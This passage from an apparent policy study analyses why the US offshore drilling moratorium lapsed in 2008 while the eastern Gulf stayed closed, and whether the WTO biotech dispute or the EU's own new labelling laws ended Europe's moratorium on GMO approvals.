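| 26 June 2007 | Exempt natural gas | 233 | 196 |

League of Conservation Voters' *Offshore Drilling* (2007) gives two tallies for the 2007 vote, 194 to 230 and 196 to 233. The official record has the second, which includes five delegates from the District of Columbia and the US territories. Subtracting their votes, two for the exemption and three against, produces the first. The ban's margin was 37 votes with the delegates and 36 without.

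The ban's margin of support in the House dropped from 105 votes to 14 within a year, then partly recovered after the Democrats won control of the chamber in November 2006. Energy prices had a lot to do with the drop. The Los Angeles Times' *Bid to Revive Offshore Gas Drilling Falls Short in House* reports that farm and manufacturing groups joined the energy industry in pressing for the exemption, and that Southern California households had just paid winter gas bills 20 to 25 per cent higher than the year before. Jerry Lewis, the California Republican who chaired the Appropriations Committee, voted to keep the ban in 2005 but changed his vote in 2006, and his spokesman said that rising energy prices had persuaded him.

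In the second vote of 2006, six weeks after voting to keep the ban, the House passed a bill by Bobby Jindal, a Louisiana Republican, by 45 votes. The bill would have let states allow drilling as close as three to seven miles from shore. So a House majority was already willing in 2006 to loosen the ban if states had a say. The Senate did not pass Jindal's bill, and the ban continued.

Members voted by region as well as by party. In 2007 more than 30 Democrats, nine of them from Texas, voted for Peterson's exemption, while 14 of Florida's 16 Republicans voted against it. California's Republicans were less consistent. Six had defended the ban in 2006, but two of them, Ken Calvert and Ed Royce, voted to loosen it a year later.

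### A summer without a vote

In June 2008 Peterson proposed a broader amendment, which would have opened waters between 50 and 200 miles from shore to oil companies as well. The subcommittee that drafts the Interior bill rejected it, with nine Democrats against and six Republicans in favour, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *US House subcommittee rejects Peterson's latest OCS amendment*. The full Appropriations Committee was to take up the bill next, but Democrats cancelled the meeting two hours before it began. Republicans suspected that Democrats feared losing, and Peterson told reporters that the vote would have been "extremely close" (The Hill's *Canceled markup spares Dems tough vote on offshore drilling*).

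On 26 June Lewis, by then the committee's senior Republican, tried another approach. The committee was meeting to amend a bill for the labour, health and education departments, and he offered the entire Interior bill as an amendment to force a vote on drilling. In *Statement by Ranking Member Lewis on the Lewis Amendment* (2008), he called the Interior bill "virtually the only vehicle" before Congress that year that could affect gas prices. David Obey, the Wisconsin Democrat who now chaired the committee, abruptly adjourned the meeting. Government Executive's *House spending bill markups at a standstill* (2008) reports that he said in July there would be no more sessions to amend spending bills. Lewis then offered to keep drilling out of the other six unfinished bills in return for one vote on the ban. Roll Call's *New Effort to Restart Appropriations* (2008) says that Obey would not tell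 reporters whether he accepted.

A chairman who doubts his majority can protect a permanent ban for years by never letting members vote on it. But the rider would lapse without a vote to renew it, so Obey's refusal to hold one only used up the time left. It also left Congress with no Interior bill to pass in September. The rider could then go only into the continuing resolution, the stopgap law that would keep the whole government open after 30 September, and Bush could veto that.

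### September 2008

The Washington Times (2008) reported that by early August some Republicans were prepared to vote against funding the government unless Democrats agreed to lift the moratorium, even though many agencies would then have to close.

House Democrats answered with their own energy bill, H.R. 6899, which the House passed on 16 September by 236 to 189. It would have banned leasing within 50 miles of the coast, allowed it between 50 and 100 miles where a state agreed, and opened everything beyond 100 miles. Environmental groups had reason to dislike it, and Republicans objected to its restrictions. Oil & Gas Journal's *House Democrats plan moratoriums in continuing resolution* lists the complaints, including that neighbouring states could veto a state's decision to allow leasing and that states would get no share of the revenue.

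The White House threatened a veto the same day. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2008) objected to several provisions that had little to do with the coast, such as higher taxes on energy companies and a national requirement for renewable power. It also complained that the bill would "replace current, temporary prohibitions on OCS leasing with permanent prohibitions". The temporary prohibitions were due to expire in two weeks. If Bush did nothing, the waters within 50 miles would open to leasing along with those beyond, so he had little reason to accept a bill that permanently closed the nearer ones.

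The Senate never took up H.R. 6899. House Democrats planned to put the old ban into the stopgap law instead, but they dropped that plan on 23 September. Obey said the White House had told him that including the ban would be an absolute "nonstarter", according to Roll Call's *House CR Will Allow Drilling Ban to Expire* (2008). A spokesman for Speaker Nancy Pelosi said Obey had negotiated the best package he could "to take a budget standoff off the table", so that Congress could deal with the financial crisis. The government had just asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks.

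The large majorities for the stopgap law are very weak evidence of how many members wanted the whole coast open to drilling. The law was worth more than $600 billion. It funded the defence and homeland security departments for the year and most other agencies until 6 March 2009, and it included more than $23 billion for disaster relief and $25 billion in loans for the car industry. The House passed it on 24 September by 370 to 58 and the Senate on 27 September by 78 to 12, according to Vote Smart's voting records, and Bush signed it on 30 September. Many of the 370 must have been among the 236 House members who, eight days before the House vote, had supported a bill that would have kept drilling at least 50 miles from shore.

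The week the Democrats gave way, the liberal blog Daily Kos listed the pressures on them: an election six weeks off, defectors in their own party, polls in favour of drilling, and the chance that voters would blame them for closing the government in an economic crisis. In *End of an Era*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, blamed high gasoline prices for the loss of political will, but also said that Bush's veto threat had made the risk of a shutdown too great in an election year.

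Richard Charter, the Defenders of Wildlife lobbyist, thought the Democrats had misjudged the banking crisis. He told Grist that the administration had come "hat in hand" for the $700 billion, which should have given the Democrats leverage on offshore drilling. He may be right, but they never tested it. A government shutdown during a banking panic would have hurt both parties, but Bush, unlike the House Democrats who wanted to keep their seats, was not running again.

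Giving way also seemed to carry little risk. Obey described the moratorium as lifted "at least temporarily" and said that the next election would decide drilling policy. Oil & Gas Journal's *Democrats remove OCS leasing bans from continuing resolution* (2008) reports that the Interior Department's leasing plan, which ran to 2012, contained only one sale in the waters covered by the ban, off Virginia and tentatively set for 2011. Democrats could expect a new president to take office before any company bought a lease there. This expectation explains their choice in September better than it explains why the next Congress did not restore the ban, even with a Democrat in the White House.

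### Who had to agree

The three kinds of protection on the outer continental shelf required different people to act, and these differences match what happened to each protection.

| Protection | Needed to keep it after September 2008 | Needed to end it | What happened in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential withdrawal | Nothing until 2012 | The president alone | Lifted on 14 July |
| Yearly rider | House, Senate and president | A refusal by any one of them | Lapsed on 30 September |
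| Gulf of Mexico law of 2006 | Nothing until 30 June 2022 | House, Senate and president | Stayed in force |

If every member votes, passing a bill takes 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. A president who opposes a ban can therefore block its renewal with a veto if only 146 representatives or 34 senators support him. H.R. 6899 received 236 of the 425 votes cast in the House, 48 short of the 284 needed to override a veto.

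Even the House majority that voted to keep the ban in 2005 would not have been large enough to override a veto. It had 262 members, 63 per cent of those voting, and an override would have taken 280. (The vote was only about natural gas, so the ban on oil may have had somewhat more support.) The rider had survived partly because no president wanted to veto a spending bill over it. By September 2008 Bush did, so the fall in House support since 2005 made less difference to the outcome than it might appear.

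Had the ban been permanent, supporters of drilling would have needed to pass a repeal. Opponents could have blocked it with a majority in either chamber, or with 41 senators, since ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. Bush could not have repealed the ban without Congress. The 189 House members who voted against H.R. 6899 were enough to sustain a veto, but 29 short of the 218 needed to pass a repeal in a full House.

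Even a permanent ban might have been weakened. H.R. 6899 offered to open the waters beyond 100 miles, and about 20 senators from both parties had been working on an energy compromise since July. Gasoline prices had moved the Democratic leadership some way towards drilling before anyone had to settle the stopgap law. But if the ban had been permanent, Bush would have had to accept something like the House bill or get nothing, and the first 50 miles might well have stayed closed. On this reading, fuel prices forced the Democrats to concede some drilling, and the ban ended completely because it had an expiry date.

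Ending the drilling ban took some action, because a stopgap law usually carries the previous year's conditions forward. The text before the U.S. Congress in 2008 continued funding "under the authority and conditions" of the 2008 spending laws, and another clause forbade agencies to start any activity that had received no money in 2008. Alone, those clauses would have kept the ban going until March. The negotiators must have taken it out deliberately, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf* confirms that the law omitted it. If Congress had passed no spending law at all, the ban would still have ended, but the Interior Department would have had no new money for lease sales. The yearly deadline gave Bush an occasion every September to demand the ban's removal in exchange for keeping the government open.

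### The eastern Gulf, which stayed closed

The Gulf of Mexico Energy Security Act of 2006 makes it possible to compare two legal designs under the same price shock. According to Hagerty, it barred leasing until 30 June 2022 in the eastern Gulf within 125 miles of Florida, in the waters east of the Military Mission Line, and in parts of the central Gulf within 100 miles of Florida. The law also opened 5.8 million acres that had been under moratorium. NRDC puts the area opened at more than 8 million acres and calls the law a compromise that gave the industry new tracts and Florida a wider buffer.

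Nearly all of the eastern Gulf remained closed while the Atlantic and Pacific coasts opened, even though gasoline prices, the president, Congress and the election were the same. It remained closed because it had its own law, which neither Bush's July order nor the end of the rider affected.

It survived despite efforts to open more of the Gulf. Grist reports that the oil industry wanted more of it, and that Senator Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican, tried and failed in the last hours of the session to attach provisions opening it to other bills. DeMint needed a majority in both chambers to vote for a change, whereas the rider's opponents needed only a veto threat from Bush.

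The lapse of a second rider also suggests that yearly renewal and the politics of that autumn ended the ban. In 2007 Congress had used a spending law to stop the government from writing rules for leasing federal land in three western states for oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated. That rider was only a year old, protected no beaches and lacked the offshore ban's long bipartisan history, yet it lapsed on the same day. But oil shale was also a source of oil in a year when oil was expensive, so its lapse fits the price explanation too.

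Florida's political influence does not seem enough to explain why the eastern Gulf stayed closed to drilling. The state had 27 electoral votes, its governor had lobbied against drilling in 2006, and its members of Congress had been the most reliable Republican defenders of the ban. But that influence should also have protected Florida's Atlantic coast, which the rider covered and the 2006 law did not. NRDC warned that drilling rigs could now come within three miles of the shore anywhere on the Atlantic.

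Florida's Republicans had also softened. Adam Putnam, who represented a district in central Florida, helped lead the successful fight for the ban in May 2006 and voted to keep it again in 2007. In September 2008, as chairman of the House Republican Conference, he called the Democrats' retreat "a victory for middle-class Americans" who had suffered from high gasoline prices. His change of position is good evidence for the price explanation, since he had defended the ban as a member from a coastal state and then publicly abandoned it. His shift also makes it harder to credit Florida's delegation alone with keeping the eastern Gulf closed.

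Military use of the eastern Gulf is a stronger rival explanation. The armed forces train and test weapons there, and part of the boundary in the 2006 law follows the Military Mission Line. Allen Boyd, a Democrat from north Florida, had argued in 2006 that drilling near the state's shores would be "counterproductive to our national security efforts" (Office of Congressman Allen Boyd, 2006). A Republican who wanted to drill off Virginia or California in 2008 might still have hesitated to oppose the Pentagon in the Gulf. The comparison with Florida's Atlantic coast cannot settle whether this explanation is right, because the Military Mission Line lies in the Gulf.

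The 2006 bargain may have mattered too. Companies had just gained millions of acres under it, and holders of existing leases in the closed area could exchange them for credits worth slightly more than $60 million in total. The rider offered oil companies nothing in return for its closures. An industry recently compensated for a closure has less reason to oppose it, at least for a few years.

With only one law of this kind to examine, it is impossible to separate the effect of its legal form from the effects of the military's interest and the bargain. The form probably explains a good deal, because the Congress that dropped the rider would have had to pass a new law to open the eastern Gulf, and DeMint could not get even a late amendment through. High prices can still be part of the explanation. Expensive gasoline gave Bush a reason to threaten a veto and made Democrats afraid to resist it.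 It had the same effect on opinion about the eastern Gulf, but the ban there did not need renewal, so Bush had nothing to veto.

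## The case that the WTO dispute ended the European moratorium

Unlike the American rider, the European moratorium never came up for renewal. It had lasted more than four years by the spring of 2003, when the United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the WTO. A year later the EU approved a new GMO. The simplest explanation is that the EU gave way because it faced a case it was likely to lose.

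The EU had also failed several times to restart approvals before anyone sued. In 2000 Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, indicated that the ban would end by December. In December she said that governments wanted more legal proposals before they would consider lifting it, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*. In October 2001 she reportedly admitted that no end was in sight. A stricter directive took effect a year later, but still no product was approved. In February 2003 David Byrne, the health commissioner, told governments that "we must lift the moratorium", but they kept it. American lawyers later quoted his remark to the WTO panel in USTR's *Oral Statement of the United States* (2004). Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, written from the exporters' side, says that the three countries sued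 because they had lost patience with repeated promises.

Before the WTO complaint, commissioners had spent almost three years calling for an end to the moratorium, and no new products had been approved. The first approval came within about a year of the complaint.

### From complaint to ruling

The United States and Canada opened the dispute on 13 May 2003 by requesting consultations, the talks that WTO members must hold before a panel can hear a complaint. Argentina did the same the next day. Egypt was also a complainant at first but withdrew (Peel 2005, *GMO Trade Wars*). The three countries that went ahead grew about 80 per cent of the world's GM crops, according to *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

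The talks failed, and on 7 August each country asked for a panel. WTO members put off the decision at their first meeting, then set up a single panel on 29 August to hear all three complaints, numbered DS291 (United States), DS292 (Canada) and DS293 (Argentina). The panel was to judge what the EU had been doing up to that day. It had no members until 4 March 2004, when the WTO's director-general chose them at the complainants' request.

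The United States filed its first written argument on 30 April 2004, and the European Communities (2004), as the EU was known at the WTO, filed its defence on 17 May. Two days later the Commission, acting alone because the member governments could not agree, approved Bt-11, an insect-resistant sweetcorn. The approval covered only food use, so farmers still could not plant it. The panel held its first hearing two weeks after the approval.

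WTO panels normally have six months to finish. This panel's chairman announced delays seven times between July 2004 and March 2006, partly because all the parties kept asking for more time and partly because the panel decided to consult scientists. The parties received a confidential draft on 7 February 2006, and two campaign groups, the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy and Friends of the Earth, soon posted it on their websites. The final report came out on 29 September 2006. Nobody appealed, and WTO members adopted it on 21 November, according to a one-page summary of the case, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

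### The trade at stake

The best-known estimate of the damage is the US State Department's claim of at least $300 million in lost sales of GM maize and soy to the EU. IATP, which opposed the complaint, cited the figure in a briefing, which GMWatch summarised in *Stakes High in U.S./EC Genetically Modified Crops Dispute at WTO*. Commentators usually treat it as a yearly loss, but the summary gives it only "as of 2002", with neither the period it covers nor the calculation behind it, so it is best read as one side's claim.

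Even a freeze on only new approvals could cost a lot, because American grain handlers mix maize from many farms, and a cargo containing one variety that the EU had not approved could not legally be sold there.

IATP doubted that winning the case would bring these sales back. It pointed out in a press release, reprinted in GMWatch's *WTO GM ruling threatens precautionary approach* (2006), that the EU's new rules required labels on GM food and that supermarkets did not stock it because customers refused it. That argument is stronger for food on supermarket shelves than for animal feed, which shoppers never see. If it is even partly right, the moratorium caused less than the full $300 million in lost sales.

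The United States also worried about markets outside Europe. According to an analysis by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, it told the panel that the moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict trade in GM products and hold back research. A win at the WTO could discourage other countries from copying the EU, regardless of what happened to maize sales in Europe.

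British officials had feared a trade conflict as early as June 1999. In the autumn of 2001 the United States and Canada complained about the moratorium in the WTO committee that deals with food safety measures. The moratorium continued anyway, so if trade pressure ended it, the formal case must have added something the earlier pressure lacked.

### The rules the EU was accused of breaking

The complainants relied mainly on the SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health. It took effect with the WTO itself on 1 January 1995, according to the WTO introduction reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law (2017). A country may choose how much protection it wants, even more than international standards provide, but the agreement limits how it may go about it. Three of its rules decided this case:

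- Article 5.1 requires a country to base a protective measure on an assessment of the risk. Article 2.2 adds that it may not maintain the measure without sufficient scientific evidence.
- Article 5.7 allows a temporary measure where the science is insufficient. The country must base it on the information available, look for more, and review the measure within a reasonable time.
- Article 8 and Annex C require a country that runs an approval procedure to complete it "without undue delay".

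To decide whether the moratorium rested on a risk assessment, as the first of these rules required, the panel would have had to consider whether the risks of GMOs as a group could justify stopping all of them. The last rule, against undue delay, only required it to examine the length of each delay and the reasons for it.

In USTR's *Executive Summary of the First Submission of the United States* (2004), the United States asked only that the EU reach decisions under its existing approval procedures, and did not object to the approval system itself. The complainants challenged three sets of measures, and the WTO summary gives the result for each.

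| What the complainants challenged | Undue delay | No proper risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The general moratorium | Breach | No breach |
| Delays to 27 individual products | Breach for 24 | No breach |
| Nine national bans on approved GMOs | No ruling on this ground | Breach for all nine |

### How the panel found a moratorium that nobody had declared

The EU's first defence was that the moratorium did not exist. Before the main arguments began, its lawyers complained that the three countries had not identified any specific measure. Then they argued that "casual statements" by its many representatives could not legally bind the EU. They also submitted the history of each application, which they said showed that none had stalled.

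The American lawyers replied with the EU's own words. They quoted the five governments' declaration of June 1999. They also quoted Wallström, who in July 2000 had called the moratorium "illegal and not justified", and Byrne, who had spoken of "a complete standstill". Their most damaging exhibit was probably the newest, a background paper for a meeting of EU ministers on 26 April 2004, three weeks before the EU told the panel there had never been a moratorium. The paper said that approving Bt-11 "would bring an end to the current moratorium".

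They then used the application histories as evidence against the EU. Spain had sent a variety of insect-resistant cotton to the Commission with a favourable opinion in November 1997, and the EU's scientific committee had cleared it in July 1998. In February 1999 the committee of national officials failed to reach a qualified majority. The directive required the Commission to send the file to ministers "without delay". Instead, the EU's own chronology shows an "Inter-Service Consultation" beginning in May 1999, a step that the American lawyers could not find in EU law, and has no further entry until July 2001. A second cotton variety also entered this consultation in May 1999, and its record is blank until January 2003. Two types of rapeseed had passed every European stage, but France never gave the required final consent.

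Requests for more data don't easily explain these gaps, since none appears in them. The panel accepted that there had been a moratorium. According to InforMEA, it called the moratorium general because it covered every application pending in August 2003, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel dated its start to the month of the five governments' declaration.

### Why the panel ruled only on delay

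The complainants also wanted the panel to treat the moratorium itself as a protective measure, which would have required a risk assessment. The American lawyers cited the dictionary to argue that an unwritten suspension was still a "procedure" in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, they said, a government could escape the agreement by not writing its policy down.

The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the governments and the Commission had decided when to take final decisions on GMOs, not what level of protection Europeans should have. It concluded that the moratorium was not an SPS measure and so needed no risk assessment. But the approval procedures were subject to the SPS Agreement, and the moratorium had affected how they operated, so the panel found that the EU had broken the rule against undue delay in those procedures.

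Sungjoon Cho, a trade lawyer, doubted this distinction in ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. He wrote that a moratorium on approvals is arguably just one way of applying the approval law, and the panel did treat that law as an SPS measure. If it had treated the moratorium the same way, it would have had to decide whether a blanket halt had a scientific basis. *Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), a post on a trade law blog, calls this question a "hot potato" and suggests that the panel's approach gave each side something. That is speculation about motive, but the panel did avoid ruling on the hardest question.

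No earlier panel had interpreted the phrase "undue delay". According to Wüger, the parties agreed that the reasons for a delay counted as well as its length. The EU said its delay was justified because governments had needed more information from companies and the EU had been writing better laws. The panel rejected this defence of the general moratorium. USTR summarised the panel's finding as that the EU had offered no scientific or regulatory justification. So governments could not stop processing applications while they waited for new rules, which was what the five governments had said in 1999 they would do.

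The panel then examined the 27 products one at a time. Eighteen were waiting for approval under the directive on releasing GMOs, and the other nine were foods under the 1997 regulation. Nine of the eighteen had stalled at the Commission, one of them for six years and five months. The EU's scientists had already found no evidence of likely harm from any of the stalled nine. Wallström had said of the products in the queue, many of which were varieties of GMOs that the EU had already approved, "There is no science that says these are more or less dangerous than others." The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 cases.

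### Why the national bans failed

The WTO panel ruled against the nine national bans on stronger grounds. Austria had banned three types of GM maize, Germany and Luxembourg had each banned one, and Italy had banned four in a single decree. France had banned two types of GM rapeseed, and Greece had stopped imports of one.

The EU argued that the nine bans were temporary measures of the kind Article 5.7 permits. But that article applies only where there is too little scientific evidence to assess the risk, and the EU's own committees had assessed it twice, once before approving the products and again when the governments objected. The panel concluded that the evidence was sufficient, so Article 5.7 did not apply. It then found that none of the bans rested on a risk assessment as the agreement defines one.

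The Commission's lawyers had to defend bans that the Commission's own scientists had found unjustified. The complainants' best evidence against the bans was the same evidence the EU relied on most to show that GMOs could be assessed safely.

### What the panel did not decide

The panel did not decide whether GMOs are safe. FoodNavigator's *WTO GM food ruling ignores safety question* (2006) quotes the WTO's statement that it had not examined whether biotech products "in general are safe or not". The panel also did not decide whether they are "like" their conventional counterparts. This matters because WTO rules forbid a country to treat imports worse than similar domestic goods. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the draft ruling, lists other questions the panel did not address, including whether the EU could require approval before sale at all, which no complainant had asked.

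The EU had also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious risk before the science is settled. The panel noted that no international court had recognised it as a general principle of law, and declined to settle the question, writing that "prudence suggests that we not attempt to resolve this complex issue". It also declined to apply the Biosafety Protocol, a United Nations treaty on trade in GMOs that refers to precaution, because the treaty was not in force for any of the three complainants. The United States had not signed it, and Canada and Argentina had signed but not ratified it, according to Our World Is Not For Sale's *Final GMO panel limits application of MEAs in future WTO disputes*.

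The breach was more than a technicality, because the EU's policy consisted entirely of delay and the panel found that the EU had broken a timing rule for 24 of 27 products. Opponents of GM crops could still present the result as a narrow defeat. GMWatch's *EU refuses to fight WTO ruling* (2006) says that the panel rejected most of the complaints and found against the moratorium only "on technicalities". The EU did keep its approval laws, and the panel left room for some delays.

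### Whether the threat of losing brought the approvals

The first new approval came almost 21 months before the draft ruling and 28 months before the final one, so the ruling cannot have caused it. Any effect the dispute had must have come from the expectation of losing.

The EU had good reason to expect to lose on the question of delay. Its own commissioners had publicly called the moratorium illegal. The American lawyers also claimed that the EU's first written defence disputed only whether the moratorium was a measure under the agreement, not whether such a measure would break the rules. That is an opponent's description, but Wüger, an outside observer, also thought that a finding of undue delay would follow "almost automatically" once the panel accepted that approvals had been suspended. The EU could not block an adverse report by itself. Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions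 and recommendations* explains that a report becomes binding unless WTO members reject it by consensus, which means the winning side would also have to vote to reject it.

The penalty the EU faced for losing was small. A WTO panel can recommend that a government comply, but it cannot fine the government or award damages for past losses. WTO rules also cap any retaliatory tariffs at the value of the trade lost to the breach. If the State Department's figure was annual, that meant duties of at most about $300 million a year, a very small share of what the EU sold to the United States. The EU had already lived with such tariffs since 1999, because it kept its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle after losing a WTO case about it.

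The tariffs were also a long way off. In May 2004 the panel had been working for ten weeks. WTO members adopted its report two and a half years later, and in February 2008 the EU was still holding technical talks with the complainants, according to the WTO (2008). A commissioner deciding on Bt-11 in 2004 could reasonably assume that any American tariffs would come under a successor.

But WTO remedies address only continuing breaches, so resuming approvals before the ruling was an easy way for the EU to avoid most of the penalty. In its second round of written arguments, the EU claimed that the case was moot because, if the moratorium had ended, the panel had nothing left to rule on. The panel ruled anyway, but its draft report made no recommendation about the general moratorium. At the complainants' request, the panel added one to the final report but told the EU to comply only "if, and to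 the extent that" the moratorium still existed. Cho reports the EU's view that the recommendations would have no practical impact, since it had resumed approvals in 2004.

So new approvals helped the EU's defence. The Commission approved Bt-11 two days after telling the panel that no application had stalled, but this timing is only weak evidence that the case prompted the approval. The file had been moving towards a decision for months, and ministers had considered it in April. At most, the case could have affected the Commission's willingness to finish the procedure. The Commission was defending the EU at the WTO and would have to explain a defeat. It could also make a defeat less severe by approving products.

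There is no direct evidence that the case moved the Commission. The American lawyers searched the record for damaging remarks by commissioners, and an admission that approvals had resumed because of the dispute would have helped them greatly, but they quoted no such admission. Long before anyone sued, Wallström and Byrne gave other reasons for lifting the moratorium, chiefly that it had no legal or scientific basis. Their silence about the case proves little, since a commissioner would have suffered politically for saying that GM sweetcorn was approved because Washington had threatened tariffs.

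The nine national bans offer a better test. They faced the same complaint and the same threat of tariffs, and the case against them was stronger because the EU's own scientists had rejected the governments' evidence. If the threat of losing were enough to change European policy, the bans should have been among the first measures dropped. All nine were still in place when the first hearing opened in June 2004. After the final ruling, private-sector sources told reporters that the Commission was clearly obliged to get the bans lifted but might find it politically difficult. The test is imperfect because national governments controlled the bans, while the Commission had the last word on new approvals. Still, it suggests that the dispute had the most effect where the Commission already wanted to act.

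Even the complainants did not claim much credit. In 2006 USTR wrote that the new approvals had come "after, and perhaps in response to" its case, but denied that the approvals meant the moratorium was over. It had a legal reason for caution, because saying the moratorium had ended would have helped the EU argue that the case was moot.

In June 2004 the American lawyers had given the panel a different explanation for the Bt-11 approval. They argued that the Commission had approved the sweetcorn once the conditions that European governments had set in 1999 were met. They said it was "certainly no mere coincidence" that the EU's new labelling and tracing rules had taken effect in April, a month before the approval. They were trying to prove that the EU had held up approvals for reasons unrelated to any individual product.

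## The case that the European Union ended the moratorium for its own reasons

The Commission agreed with the American lawyers that the new labelling rules had made it possible to approve Bt-11. Announcing the approval on 19 May 2004, Byrne said that he and Wallström had proposed strict laws on labelling and tracing three years earlier, that the member states had voted for them, and that they had applied since April. According to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004), the Commission thought the moratorium legally indefensible, especially now that all the rules the governments had asked for were in place. On this account, the moratorium was meant to last until better laws were in force, and approvals would have resumed in about 2004 even if the United States had never complained.

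Murphy and Levidow describe the moratorium's purpose in the same way. In the *Introduction* to their study of the conflict, they write that European politicians imposed the halt in 1999 to regain control, after public protests had led large retailers to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand foods. The politicians made clear that the halt would last until new and revised legislation restored public confidence.

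### What the new laws required, and when they came

Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 directive under which approvals had stalled. A single approval still covered the whole EU, but a first approval now lasted ten years at most. Authorities had to consult the public and keep registers showing where GM crops grew, and every GMO on the market had to carry a label. Companies had to phase out genes that confer resistance to antibiotics used in medicine, with a deadline of the end of 2004 for products on sale, according to *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2001), the European Parliament's summary of the final text. A Commission briefing, Times Higher Education's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU*, also lists a requirement that companies monitor long-term effects after approval, including effects from interactions between GMOs.

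Regulation 1829/2003 required a scientific evaluation of each GM food or animal feed before the EU's political bodies decided on it. A crop likely to be used as both had to meet both sets of criteria. Food made from a GMO needed a label, but meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed did not. The European Parliament's *Genetically modified food and feed* (2003) explains that sellers could leave accidental traces of up to 0.9 per cent unlabelled.

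Regulation 1830/2003 required every business in the food chain to keep a record of GM content and pass it on to the next. If a hazard came to light later, authorities could find the product and withdraw it. The rule also applied to imports, so American exporters faced the cost of keeping GM and conventional crops apart from the farm onwards. That cost is a main theme of Seifert's *The Transatlantic Conflict over Biotechnology and the Hegemony of Physical Risk*, written while the WTO case was still pending.

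The May 2003 complaint came near the end of this legislative programme. Most of the dates below come from Parltrack's *Genetically modified food and feed*, the European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (1998), and EU Monitor's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 February 1998 | The Commission proposes the future Directive 2001/18 |
| October 1998 | Last approvals before the halt |
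| 12 March 2001 | The Council adopts the directive, with France and Italy abstaining |
| 25 July 2001 | The Commission proposes the two regulations |
| 3 July 2002 | Parliament's first vote on the food and feed regulation |
| 17 October 2002 | Deadline for governments to write the directive into national law |
| 17 March 2003 | The Council settles its position on the food and feed regulation |
| **13 May 2003** | **The United States and Canada complain to the WTO** |
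| 2 July 2003 | Parliament's second vote, on both regulations |
| 22 July 2003 | The Council approves the food and feed regulation |
| 22 September 2003 | Parliament and Council sign it |
| 18 April 2004 | Both regulations begin to apply |

All three proposals came before the complaint, so it cannot have caused them. The Commission proposed the directive eight months before approvals stopped, so the directive was not a response to the moratorium either. The Commission proposed the two regulations almost 22 months before the United States complained, and by the time of the complaint the Council had already taken its position on the food and feed law.

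The complaint could still have hurried the last steps. Parliament and the Council finished the food and feed regulation within ten weeks of the complaint, after spending nearly 20 months on the earlier stages. But Parliament's vote was due by late July in any case, because the EU treaty gave it three months for a second reading, or four with an extension, and that period had begun in late March.

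The content of the laws also fits the Commission's account. According to Seifert, Washington had repeatedly criticised the labelling and tracing proposals and feared that labels would put European shoppers off GM food. A Commission writing laws mainly to placate the United States would hardly have chosen these.

### How the Commission approved Bt-11

By 2004, Europeans had been eating Bt-11 maize for years. The EU had approved the grain in April 1998 for import, processing and animal feed, and it went into maize oil, snacks and soft drinks. The new application covered only sweetcorn, fresh or tinned. Novartis filed it in the Netherlands on 11 February 1999, under the 1997 regulation on novel foods, and it later passed to Syngenta.

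*Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004) records that in May 2000 Dutch assessors found the sweetcorn as safe as the conventional kind. The Commission sent their report to the other governments, which objected, and in December it asked the EU's Scientific Committee on Food for an opinion. The committee agreed with the Dutch in April 2002, but the Commission did not put the product to a vote for another 20 months. Part of that time may have been spent on a test to detect Bt-11 in food, which inspectors needed to enforce the labelling rules. The decision describes a trial of such a test by a network of European laboratories but gives no date for it.

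In December 2003 the committee of national officials split six to six, with three abstentions. The Commission sent its proposal to the Council on 4 February 2004, and the Council had three months to act. Agriculture ministers voted on 26 April, eight days after the labelling and tracing rules began to apply. The table shows the two votes beside the declarations of June 1999. FoodNavigator's *Key GM food vote disappoints and delights* (2003) is the source for the December votes. The April votes come from the Commission's press release, published by Times Higher Education as *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004).

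| Countries | Declaration, June 1999 | December 2003 | April 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg | Suspend approvals | Against | Against |
| Italy | Suspend approvals | Abstained | For |
| Austria | Precaution | Against | Against |
| Belgium, Germany | Precaution | Abstained | Abstained |
| Spain | Precaution | For | Abstained |
| Finland, Netherlands, Sweden | Precaution | For | For |
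| Portugal | None | Against | Against |
| Britain, Ireland | None | For | For |
| *Weighted votes for / against / abstaining* | | *33 / 29 / 25* | *35 / 29 / 23* |

Supporters had 35 of the 62 votes they needed to approve the product. Opponents had only 29, and rejecting it also required a qualified majority. The decision therefore fell to the Commission, which adopted its own proposal on 19 May.

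The votes suggest that most of the opposing governments had not changed their minds. Four of the five that had demanded labelling and tracing rules in 1999 got those rules and still voted no. Only Italy changed sides, and the new rules may well be the reason, but Spain moved from support to abstention over the same months. FoodNavigator's *GM food imports imminent* (2004) reports that EuropaBio, the European biotechnology industry's association, made the same complaint when the ministers voted.

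The governments may have had reasons to reject Bt-11 in particular. France's food safety agency had raised concerns about it in November 2003, though the Commission said they contained no new science. But at the end of June 2004 the Council deadlocked again over a different maize, NK603, according to Times Higher Education's *Maize Genetically Modified* (2004).

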